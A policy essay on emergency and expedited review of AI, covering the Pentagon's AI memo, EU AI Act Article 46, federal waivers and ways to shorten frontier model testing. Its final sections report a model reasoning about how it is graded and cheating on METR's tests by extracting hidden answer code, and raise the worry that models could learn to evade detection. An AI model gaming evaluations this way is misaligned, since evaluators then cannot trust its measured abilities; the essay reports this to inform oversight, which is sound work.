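According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, an approved weapon must go through testing and evaluation again if its operating state changes, for example because it has learned from new data. The tests must show that it still has its safety features. This requirement fits poorly with the January memo's goal of frequent model updates. A weapon that relied on a frontier model would need new tests whenever the Pentagon replaced the model, and if the tests took longer than the interval between releases, the weapon would never have the latest model.

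The board's authority could in principle extend to the directive, because the directive is Pentagon policy and not a statute. But the memo does not mention the directive, and it would be odd for an under secretary's board to waive a review when the directive leaves that decision to the deputy secretary.

Much military AI falls outside this review. The directive exempts cyber capabilities, and a model that suggests targets to a person who decides whether to attack is not an autonomous weapon. During this year's war with Iran, Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through a targeting system made by Palantir, to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites this as evidence that AI is now central to American warfare. If officers have only seconds to consider each suggestion, a formal human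 decision may provide less protection than the directive's categories imply.

In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to anticipate systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon acknowledges in the new text that relying exclusively on AI would raise serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official told reporters that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

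The June directive gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, which he must then review every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. A week after Trump signed the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to warn Hegseth about the danger of a hasty revision and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) points out that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the present review to particular weapons, so outsiders would find it hard to judge the effect of any change.

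The scope of the review is also disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is, and favors updating the existing definitions over replacing them. A narrower definition could exempt more weapons from senior review without anyone having to declare an urgent need.

### Delay as an operational risk

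The Pentagon's case for faster approval is that a unit waiting for approval is also taking a risk. In his January speech, Hegseth said that barriers such as testing and authorization would now count as operational risks, not just bureaucratic inconveniences. He complained of staff processes that take months or years. An enemy that adopts a better model sooner may find targets faster or break into a network that an older model failed to protect.

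The history of the MRAP supports part of this argument, since troops stayed in vulnerable vehicles for two years while officials mishandled a request. Delay is a bigger problem with frontier models because they become outdated so quickly. A year-long review could end with the approval of a model that its developer no longer sells. The newer model may also be safer. Hegseth's memo describes frontier models as becoming more robust all the time, and a unit that has to keep using an old model is left with its faults.

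But the memo doesn't leave officials to compare the two kinds of risk themselves. It instructs them to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning roughly that a model may not behave as its users intend. That cannot be equally true of every use. A clerk can correct a model's mistake on a travel form, but if a model misidentifies a school as a barracks, many people could be killed before anyone notices. A month's delay would have to do great harm to justify that risk. The memo has no separate rule for uses like this.

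Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, objects that the memo makes governance a negotiable exception instead of the baseline. Normally a program must pass a test unless someone justifies a waiver, but once the test counts as a "blocker", the people who want to keep it have to justify it. She also points out that the Pentagon is losing procurement staff to retirements, buyouts and layoffs while asking those who remain to use more judgment.

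Waivers already existed, but in the urgent procurement pathway an official must first establish an urgent need for particular equipment. Tillipman's objection is strongest where the board can waive a test without finding such a need. It is weaker where the board waives duplicate security reviews, which were never a useful baseline.

Tillipman also criticizes the memo's contract terms. Hegseth ordered that contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use", which she argues shifts the job of managing risk from the vendor to the government. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon then took coercive measures against the company, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Holland & Knight suggests that some vendors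 may need separate military and commercial products. If they do, tests of the commercial version's safeguards will be poor evidence about the military version, and the Pentagon will need to do more of its own testing.

Kane and Chaudhry are more supportive of the reforms. They think many of the barriers were long overdue for removal, but that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate the AI it can now deploy. In May it increased the number of frontier vendors approved for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff and facilities. They also criticize the June directive for requiring assurance without naming an office to provide it or funding the work.

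Their most interesting argument is that cutting evaluation could slow adoption. If nobody has worked out when a model fails, troops may learn to distrust it and stop using it. They also warn of the opposite problem, automation bias, in which people defer to a confident and detailed answer. Both are plausible when users cannot tell good answers from bad ones, because some will trust the model too much and others will give up on it after one bad experience.

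Kane and Chaudhry illustrate how unreliable the models can be with a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Newer models may do much better. The range is more relevant than either figure because it shows how little one can infer about a particular model or task from a general reputation for accuracy.

Testing may not have been the main cause of delay. The memo gave the Pentagon six months to demonstrate its priority AI projects. The Pentagon missed that deadline in July despite the new board, and by mid-August it had made no statement about their progress, Kane and Chaudhry report. The causes are not public. If the delays came from poor data or a shortage of engineers, waiving tests would save little time.

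### What GAO found in ten projects

GAO's October review examined how Pentagon teams handle the risks of AI in practice. The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each, including systems that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. GAO compared the answers with the department's six "Responsible AI" tenets of 2021, which cover areas such as oversight, verification and monitoring. GAO's Alissa Czyz told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and do not have the force of a formal instruction (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, KJZZ).

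Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets. The less reassuring answers were:

- six of the ten officials said that their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment
- four said that the project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets
- three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment

The first answer is not necessarily bad news, because a team that has found risks has at least looked for them. The other four projects may be safer or just less thoroughly examined. The second answer is ambiguous. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that these four officials said no requirements matched the tenets, which is stronger than saying that the requirements were not fully aligned. The third is the most worrying for any fast track, because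 monitoring after deployment is supposed to catch what the tests missed. Still, some of the projects were at an early stage, and a monitoring plan may exist even if the official doesn't know about it.

Ten projects cannot show how common these problems are among the 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon reported in February. Even if GAO had chosen the projects at random, a result of four out of ten would have a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74%. The officials also described their own projects, and GAO had no comparable survey from before the January memo, so it could not measure the memo's effect. The sample does show that at least three teams were developing military AI without their own representative knowing whether anyone would keep monitoring it.

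GAO's department-wide findings do not depend on the sample. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The division in charge had filled three of its ten authorized positions as of February, and officials did not expect to fill the rest while the CDAO was restructuring. A council where different parts of the department discussed problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. That gap began more than a year before Hegseth's memo, so the memo did not cause it, but he has asked for faster deployment from an organization that was already behind on oversight.

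GAO recommended giving the council a charter and addressing the staffing shortage. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, the Pentagon agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by October 22.

### Whether this is an emergency track

The January memo uses emergency language, but the board can act without any official declaring an emergency. Hegseth expects the military AI race to last for the foreseeable future, and his instructions have no end date. They took effect before the war with Iran and remained in effect afterward. A system that gets a waiver does not have to be given the missed test later.

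The memo therefore amounts to a faster ordinary track with a standing power to make exceptions. This is a reasonable approach to some delays. If a security review takes a year because five offices repeat the same work, the Pentagon should fix it permanently without waiting for a crisis. But a permanent change needs a different justification from an emergency one. In an emergency, an official can accept weak evidence because people are in danger now and the permission will soon end. Someone who removes a test permanently should be able to show that it was not worth running in ordinary times, which the memo does not require the board to do.

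Hegseth took a more careful approach to weapons that shoot down or disable drones. In a memo signed on September 28, he also treated delay as a risk, but told commanders to weigh it alongside the risk of using the equipment, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials can give interim, conditional or time-limited approval when testing points to low or manageable risk, and finish the longer documentation later. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. If a requester gets no answer within 30 days, they notify the secretary's office. The services cannot repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to the department's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

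Hegseth issued a corrected copy of his counter-drone guidance in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), so some of these details may have changed. The September version does not require a declared emergency either, but it is closer to an expedited review than the AI memo is, because an interim approval depends on test results and can expire. It would be harder to apply to frontier models, because engineers can usually tell when a jammer has a new antenna, but a vendor's update may change a model's behavior in ways that nobody notices without rerunning the tests.

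## What counts as an emergency and who declares it

An expedited review needs a rule about when people may use it. The Pentagon's AI memo, which lets the Barrier Removal Board waive tests at any time, has no such rule. A good one would have to answer five questions:

- What has to be happening, and how serious must it be?
- Who decides?
- What evidence does that person need?
- How long does the decision last?
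- Who can overturn it?

A loose test for emergencies lets through false alarms, as when the FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine in one day, but a strict test makes it easier for officials to do nothing. Even without a strict test, troops in Iraq waited years for better vehicles.

How strict the criteria for declaring an emergency should be depends on what the declaration allows. If it only moves a model to the front of the testers' queue, a false alarm delays other developers by a few days. If it lets a developer skip the tests of whether a model stays inside its sandbox, a false alarm could put an untested agent on hospital networks. The rule could set a low bar for moving a model up the queue and a high bar for skipping the sandbox tests.

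An emergency test is harder to interpret loosely when it includes numbers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and that separate guidelines sort incidents at generative AI services into four levels of severity. The paper defines an AI catastrophe as one likely to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. These documents cover emergencies caused by AI, but a similar threshold could apply to emergencies that AI would help remedy.

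A severe crisis does not by itself create a need for a particular model, so the trigger should also require a finding that the model would help more than tools already on the market.

### Article 46 of the EU AI Act

The EU has an emergency rule specifically for AI. Its AI Act treats certain uses as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or running safety functions in a power grid. Before selling a high-risk system, a company ordinarily has to complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. For most of the listed uses, the company does the assessment itself.

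Article 46 of the EU AI Act lets a national market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale, allow a system into use before its assessment is complete (Council of the European Union, 2024). Someone must first submit a request justified by exceptional reasons of public security or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. An attack on hospitals would probably qualify, but a developer's wish to launch before a competitor would not.

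The permission covers specific systems in one country and lasts for a limited period while the company finishes the assessment. The company must do so without undue delay, but Article 46 sets no maximum number of days.

The authority can give permission only if it concludes that the system complies with the Act's requirements, which is a much higher standard than the one for an EUA. Oddly, this means a company that would ordinarily assess its own system has to convince an official in an emergency. If it could finish its own assessment within a week, it might not bother with the emergency route.

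Police and civil protection authorities may use a system without first getting permission in a justified case of urgency, either for exceptional reasons of public security or because of a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. They must request permission during the use or afterward, without undue delay. If permission is refused, they must stop immediately and discard all results and outputs.

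The duty to discard outputs gives the police less reason to act first and hope for approval later. The same duty would work badly for software repairs, because removing the model's patches would let the attackers back in. An emergency rule for AI releases would need an exception for outputs that people have checked and that would be dangerous to remove.

The national authority must tell the European Commission and the other member states about each permission, leaving out sensitive police data. They have 15 calendar days to object, and if nobody does, the permission counts as justified. If another member state objects or the Commission has doubts, the Commission consults the member state and companies concerned, then decides whether the permission is justified. If it isn't, the national authority must withdraw it.

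Other governments are useful judges here because they do not face the same local pressure to act. But under Article 46 the permission stays in force while they consider it, so a two-week emergency could be over before anyone objects. Objections would be more useful against longer permissions.

Article 46 would not apply to most releases of frontier models. It covers high-risk systems, not general-purpose models as such, so a model like Claude is covered only as part of a high-risk system. A scanner that looks for flaws in hospital software probably would not count as high-risk. The Act requires no approval for the general-purpose model itself, so there is none for an emergency rule to speed up. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

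The high-risk duties have not started yet either. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It left Article 46 unchanged, but there is little for the article to exempt anyone from until those dates. Nobody can yet say how readily authorities will accept a company's reasons as exceptional.

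### Waivers in American civilian agencies

American civilian agencies can waive safety requirements for AI without an emergency. These waivers apply to an agency's use of AI, not to a developer's release of a model. Vought (2025), the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), set the rules in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The rules cover "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, health or safety. Agencies must test these systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them and train their operators. The rules exempt national security systems and the intelligence agencies.

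An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that meeting it would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The first ground would suit an emergency review well, because officials could use it to waive a test if the delay would do more harm than the test would prevent. The second is much looser, since officials could describe many ordinary deadlines as critical.

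The procedure for a waiver is stricter than the criteria for granting one. The chief AI officer cannot delegate the decision and must certify each year that the waiver is still valid. The officer must also report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, with the justification and evidence, and the agency must publish a summary. The choice of official is less convincing, because Vought's memo also gives the person who can excuse a system from testing the job of championing the agency's AI goals.

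OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report their waivers, but no government-wide total seems to be public. Agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), an unofficial tally, counts 445 high-impact systems.

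Federal agencies had until April 3, 2026, to meet the requirements for high-impact AI systems or stop using them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that most agencies did not mention waivers in their inventories and that the Department of Energy was one of the few using one. Its chief AI officer had waived the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department classified that tool as not high-impact, so the tool apparently didn't need the waiver.

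Agencies have easier ways to avoid the required tests than getting a waiver, so the scarcity of waivers does not show that they ran all the tests. FedScoop found that several agencies removed the high-impact label from some of their systems around the deadline. The Department of Energy did so for two Microsoft Copilot tools, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a records system. AI Analytics counts 110 systems that agencies decided were not high-impact, even though they belong to categories presumed to be high-impact. Many of these decisions may be right, since an office assistant is rarely the main basis for a decision about someone's rights. Agencies can also run a small, temporary pilot without meeting the minimum requirements if the chief AI officer certifies it.

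Developers could avoid an emergency track for AI releases in the same way. A company that can persuade officials that its model falls below the threshold for a full review does not need a declared emergency. Anyone checking whether the government uses its emergency power sparingly should therefore count these below-threshold decisions too.

### Legal authority for a compulsory process

The federal review of frontier models is voluntary, so the government needs no emergency power to shorten it, but it would need legal authority to force a developer to take part. In *Kicking the Tires*, a Lawfare article published a month before Executive Order 14409, Ball and Frazier (2026) considered three statutes that a president might use for this and doubted all of them.

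The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat restrict transactions involving foreign interests. The Communications Act of 1934 gives the president powers over communications networks in wartime and some other emergencies. Ball and Frazier think that using either law to review American companies' models would stretch it further than courts would accept.

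Ball and Frazier spend more time on the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used as the basis for a 2023 order on AI testing that President Trump rescinded in 2025. Title I of the act lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize contracts needed for national defense, and Title III lets him offer incentives for the production of critical goods. Title VII lets the government gather information from companies, for example by inspecting their books and records to find weak points in supply chains. Ball and Frazier argue that Congress meant Title VII to support the rest of the act, and that none of these powers covers compelling a company to hand over a model.

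Their argument is persuasive for routine vetting, where the link to any particular defense effort is weak. It might be less persuasive during an actual attack, because the act's definition of national defense includes protecting and restoring critical infrastructure. The president might then be able to order a developer to serve the hospital vendor ahead of other customers. Such an order would get the model to the engineers sooner, but it would not establish that the model was safe.

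Ball and Frazier also did not discuss export controls, which the government used against Anthropic the following month. Even if the government lacks a clear power to demand a review, it may have other powers that make it hard for a developer to refuse one.

The Homeland Security Act has a more useful trigger. It defines a "significant incident" as one that causes, or probably will cause, demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. Ball and Frazier think that the mass deployment of a model with strong cyber capabilities could qualify. The secretary of homeland security can declare a significant incident if one has happened or is likely to happen imminently. The declaration lasts up to 120 days and can be renewed. CISA can then use a special fund to help public and private organizations find weaknesses,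 analyze malware and protect their networks.

This declaration provides money and technical help but no power over AI developers. Congress could have it trigger an expedited review. That would give the decision to a named official and set a time limit. Congress would probably want a narrower definition, because alarming news stories can harm public confidence without putting anyone in danger.

Ball and Frazier prefer a voluntary testing period of two or three weeks. They expect developers to agree because no company wants to be blamed for a wave of attacks after releasing a model without federal testing. The White House order took a similar approach but with a longer period. If Congress instead makes review compulsory, writing an emergency exception into the same law would be safer than leaving the president to look for one elsewhere.

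### Emergencies that do not end

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, partly because emergencies declared decades earlier were still in force. Under the act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, which requires only a notice to Congress and the public. President Carter declared an emergency in November 1979 over the hostage crisis in Iran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents were still renewing the emergency more than 40 years later. By 2025, more than 40 national emergencies were in effect.

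The long list of emergencies shows that a one-year limit achieves little when the official who wants the power can renew it without new evidence. It does not mean that presidents have seized that many unwanted powers, since most of these emergencies are the legal basis for sanctions that Congress seems content to keep.

Congress can end an emergency by passing a joint resolution, but the president can veto it. In 2019, Congress voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. In April 2023, President Biden signed a joint resolution that ended the COVID-19 emergency after three years.

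Pesticides are a closer parallel to AI because emergency exemptions let farmers use a product without the ordinary safety approval. A pesticide normally needs the EPA's approval for each crop. The EPA can exempt a state from this requirement, usually for up to a year, when a pest creates an urgent, non-routine problem.

In 2015, a federal appeals court struck down the EPA's approval of the insecticide sulfoxaflor because the agency had too little evidence about the danger to bees. The EPA approved it again the next year for fewer crops, leaving out cotton and sorghum, but kept granting emergency exemptions for both. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, reported in 2019 that 10 of the 11 states with new exemptions had received them for at least four years in a row. The EPA gave ordinary approval for both crops that July.

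A newly arrived aphid was destroying the farmers' sorghum. But by the fourth summer everyone could expect the aphid to return, so it was hard to call the problem non-routine, and the exemptions had become a substitute for ordinary approval.

The EPA's rules partly address this problem. If a use has had exemptions for three years and no one has submitted a complete application for ordinary approval, the agency generally presumes that the applicants are not making reasonable progress toward it. An AI rule could go further and bar a second emergency permission until the developer has submitted the results of the postponed tests.

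Courts can also limit emergency permissions. In January 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that member states could not use them to allow seeds treated with insecticides that the EU had expressly banned. Several governments had granted such permissions repeatedly.

AI developers replace their models every few months, so a declaration that lasted a year could cover several generations of models, including some that nobody had built when the emergency began. Each model should therefore need its own permission, just as each vaccine needed its own emergency use authorization under the general declaration for COVID-19.

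### When a competitor releases first

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share evidence that they are stronger.

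The reasoning is that if attackers can already get an equally capable model elsewhere, OpenAI's filters prevent less harm than before. This is plausible for a single company, but if five companies in turn each decide that they would add only a little risk, the total could be large. The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the other developer limits how far OpenAI's can fall, but only to slightly above the level of the least careful company. OpenAI also makes all of these judgments itself, and the clause has no end date.

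Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the models it was building. In February 2026, it changed this policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

That is a serious argument against pausing alone, but it does not make competition an emergency. In a close race, few companies have a significant lead, so an exception for companies without one would apply most of the time and is better understood as a change to the ordinary rule.

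A competitor's release may weaken the case for an expedited review. If the hospital vendor can already buy a model that finds the flaw, it has less need for an untested one, and a rule like the FDA's on adequate alternatives would exclude the second model from expedited review. The second developer would lose sales by waiting, but the public would lose much less.

### An attack, a pandemic and a race

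Of these three situations, a cyberattack in progress is the strongest case for an expedited review. In the hospital example, CISA could confirm from its own information that attackers were exploiting the flaw, without relying on the developer's word. The vendor would also need to show that it had tried the models already on sale and that the delay came from finding or repairing the flaw.

The secretary of homeland security could make the declaration, and government testers could decide whether this model qualified. The permission could last three weeks, until the full review was due to finish. That leaves little time for an appeal, so a second agency should be able to stop the model's use immediately. Any extension should require new evidence that the attack was continuing and the model was helping.

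A pandemic easily meets a test of severity, and the health secretary can already declare a public health emergency. Whether an unreleased AI model would help is less clear. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after scientists published the virus's genome, but the vaccine did not get emergency use authorization until December. A model that designed vaccines faster would have saved almost none of that time. One that could predict which treatments would fail might have saved more, if researchers had good evidence that its predictions were reliable.

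A capable model could also help someone cause the next biological emergency. Officials might reasonably give a few laboratories early access for a named task, but a pandemic would be a poor reason to release the model to everyone. The declaration could last for years. The one behind the COVID-19 EUAs remained in force after the government ended the public health emergency in May 2023. Each permission for a model would therefore need its own, much shorter end date.

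A competitor's faster progress meets almost none of the conditions. No particular event starts or ends the race, and much of the evidence about who is ahead comes from companies that want to release their own models. If the competitor is in a hostile country, the evidence may also be secret. The president could probably still declare an emergency, because the National Emergencies Act does not define "emergency". A review law that listed acceptable reasons, as Article 46 does, would make it harder to skip tests under such a general declaration.

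The best argument for acting before attacks begin is that defenders lose time by waiting. Suppose a foreign developer announces that anyone will be able to download its new model in ten days, and government tests show that the model can break into widely used hospital software. That threat is specific and has a date, so it could meet a test for incidents that are likely to happen imminently. It would justify giving the software's engineers early access to a stronger American model so they could fix the flaws first, but not releasing that model to the public, which would give attackers a second, better tool.

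## What a shorter review leaves out, and when it is worth it

After an official declares an emergency, someone still has to decide how to shorten the review. Some methods only cost money, but others leave the reviewers knowing less about the model. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the delay causes.

### Six ways to save time

Running steps in parallel loses no evidence as long as everyone tests the same version, but it costs money. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that before the public launch of GPT-5.6, a family of three models, the company used over 700,000 hours of chip time on automated searches for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. That work would take one chip about 80 years and ten thousand chips about three days, although some searches have to wait for others, because an attack that almost works suggests what to try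 next. Parallel work can also be wasted if one team finds a hole and the developer changes the filter that another team is testing.

Testers can also start before the model is finished. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how Britain's AISI tested a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. But early results may not hold for the final version. On some tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of OpenAI's three models, reasoned about how it would be graded much less often late in its training than earlier, so early and late testers would have reported different rates. Preparation that doesn't involve the model avoids this risk. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests standard contracts and access arranged in advance, so that evaluators can start work quickly after an incident. Both would help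 just as much before an urgent release.

Another method is to reuse results from a similar model. When METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied on its earlier finding that small steps beyond GPT-5 were unlikely to produce a model that could automate AI research or spread copies of itself. It still measured the new model's abilities and looked for risky changes in its design and training. Ordinary reviews also reuse results. METR's (2025) template for company safety policies, based mainly on the EU's code of practice, has a section on "similarly safe or safer models".

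This method misses evidence when the two models are less alike than they seem. OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models "High", its second-highest risk level, in both biology and cybersecurity. It had never before given that rating to the smaller, faster models in a family. A reviewer who relied on the record of OpenAI's earlier small models would have missed the change.

One way to shorten a review is to test the model only for its intended use. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 covers health advice, image inputs and whether the model treats users with men's and women's names differently. Engineers using the model to repair hospital software could do without those results. They would still need the test of whether it overwrites other people's work, and would want to know that GPT-5.6 goes beyond users' instructions more often than GPT-5.5 does, though still rarely. Narrow testing leaves every other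 use unexamined, which is a serious gap if the limits on access to the model fail but matters little otherwise.

A postponed test can still produce the evidence, but only after some people have the model. OpenAI continued to test GPT-5.6 after giving it to its first partners on June 26, 2026, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). The public launch came 13 days later. OpenAI wrote that the partners had helped it strengthen the safeguards. A new point in the summary of its July card is that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, though it is unclear how much of this came from the preview. On August 3, 25 days after the launch, OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that is especially good at slipping malicious instructions into the material a model reads.

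Dropping a test permanently loses the evidence it would have provided, but some tests provide little. OpenAI uses four tests to judge whether a model could help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon. It suspects that two of them are saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the results to distinguish between them. A shorter review could probably omit one of those two, but omitting the search for jailbreaks would be much more serious.

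Parallel work and early preparation are justified even without an emergency. An agency that has not yet tried them has a weak case for cutting tests.

### A rule for deciding

When a shorter review does lose evidence, a rough rule can help to decide whether the time saved is worth it. Officials should expedite if:

B × (days saved) > p × H × r × (detection lost)

- B is the loss from each day that people wait for the model.
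- p is the chance that the model has a serious flaw.
- H is the harm that the flaw would cause under open release.
- r is the share of that harm that remains after access limits.
- Detection lost is the full review's chance of finding the flaw minus the shorter review's chance.

The left side is the benefit of speed, and the right side is the extra harm expected from a less careful review. The rule assumes that a flaw does no harm if reviewers find it, because the developer then fixes it or holds the model back.

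The figures in this example are invented. A shorter review saves 25 days. There is a 5% chance of a serious flaw, which would cause $10 billion of harm. The full review would find it 80% of the time and the shorter one 50% of the time, a difference of 30 percentage points. Without access limits, r is 1. The expected cost of the shorter review is 0.05 × $10 billion × 1 × 0.3, or $150 million.

Expediting is worth it if waiting costs more than $6 million a day. At $20 million a day, the 25 days saved are worth $500 million, and officials should expedite. They should not expedite if waiting costs $4 million a day, because the time saved is then worth only $100 million.

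Suppose that only vetted engineers get the model, and that this prevents 80% of the harm. Then r is 0.2, the expected cost falls to $30 million, and a shorter review is worthwhile at either daily figure. But limiting access can also reduce the benefit. If the vetted engineers can repair only a quarter of the affected systems, the daily benefit falls from $4 million to $1 million. The 25 days are then worth $25 million, less than the expected cost, so the model should wait for the full review. If the developer releases downloadable weights, r will stay close to 1 regardless of the license terms.

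The rule is more useful for single tests than for a whole review. With the same invented figures and no access limits, each percentage point of detection is worth $5 million. If waiting costs $4 million a day, a ten-day test that raises detection by 2 points costs $40 million in delay and is worth only $10 million, so reviewers should postpone or drop it. A one-day test that raises detection by 20 points costs $4 million and is worth $100 million. The government's check of antibody tests against stored blood samples was probably closer to the second kind, which is why skipping it in March 2020 did much more harm than good.

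The rule is for choosing between two reviews, and a model that passes the better one may still be too dangerous to release. In the example, even the full review misses the flaw one time in five, which leaves $100 million of expected harm. The shorter review leaves $250 million. Officials have to weigh the remaining expected harm against the total benefit of the release.

### What the rule leaves out

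The rule uses expected costs, so it treats a 5% chance of losing $10 billion like a certain loss of $500 million. That is reasonable for a government that makes many such decisions and can recover from any one of them, but it is a bad way to assess harm that nobody can undo, such as the escape of a new pathogen. Waiting also keeps open the choice of whether to release, which matters most for downloadable weights because downloaded copies can't be recalled. The simplest remedy is to keep releases that nobody can undo off the expedited track, since any number chosen for H would be a guess.

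The probabilities are unknown too. Nobody can estimate p, the chance of a serious flaw in a new frontier model, precisely enough to tell 5% from 20%. But if waiting costs $20 million a day, the shorter review is worthwhile only when p is below about 17%, so the official just has to judge whether p is above or below that. This is easier than estimating p exactly, and writing down the answer gives other people something definite to dispute.

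The rule also relies on honest figures. The applicant has the most to gain from a high value of B and will often supply that value. A developer that reports $8 million a day when the true figure is $4 million makes the 25 days look worth $200 million, enough to justify the shorter review. The developer's own lost sales should count for little. An estimate from CISA would be better than one from the developer, or from a hospital vendor that badly wants help. After each emergency, officials could also compare the claimed losses with the actual ones and use the result to decide how much to trust the same company's next application.

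### What extra testing time buys

The detection figures are the weakest part of the example, because no developer appears to have published what share of serious flaws its reviews catch, or how that share changes with a review's length. There is better evidence on what individual tests gain from more time.

Longer test runs sometimes reveal much more of what a model can do. ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn real software flaws into working attacks. GPT-5.6 succeeded in 24.9% of cases with a two-hour limit and in 33.7% with six hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). A tester who stopped every run at two hours would have missed about a quarter of the successes found in six hours. The runs can happen at the same time, so the longer limit adds only about four hours to a review that takes weeks.

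More time helps less when the test itself is the problem. METR usually summarizes a model's abilities as a 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. But Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold, and the result depended on how it counted those attempts:

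- as failures, which is METR's normal practice, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours
- with the cheating attempts left out, it was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours
- as successes, it was over 270 hours, far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Another week of the same tests would have added runs and perhaps narrowed the intervals, but METR would still have had to decide whether to count answers the model got by cheating. METR needed new tasks without the loopholes, and someone has to write those before the model arrives.

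METR nevertheless judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That was a sensible use of the available evidence, but the outside check therefore depended partly on the developer's own figures.

The rate of cheating also varies with the test. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples, slightly less often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI attributes METR's result to having trained Sol to be more persistent, which sometimes leads the model to keep going in ways the test forbids.

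METR found the open misbehavior somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model misbehaves much less, testers may not know whether it has improved or has learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary testing before release cannot tell which, however long it lasts, because telling the difference requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

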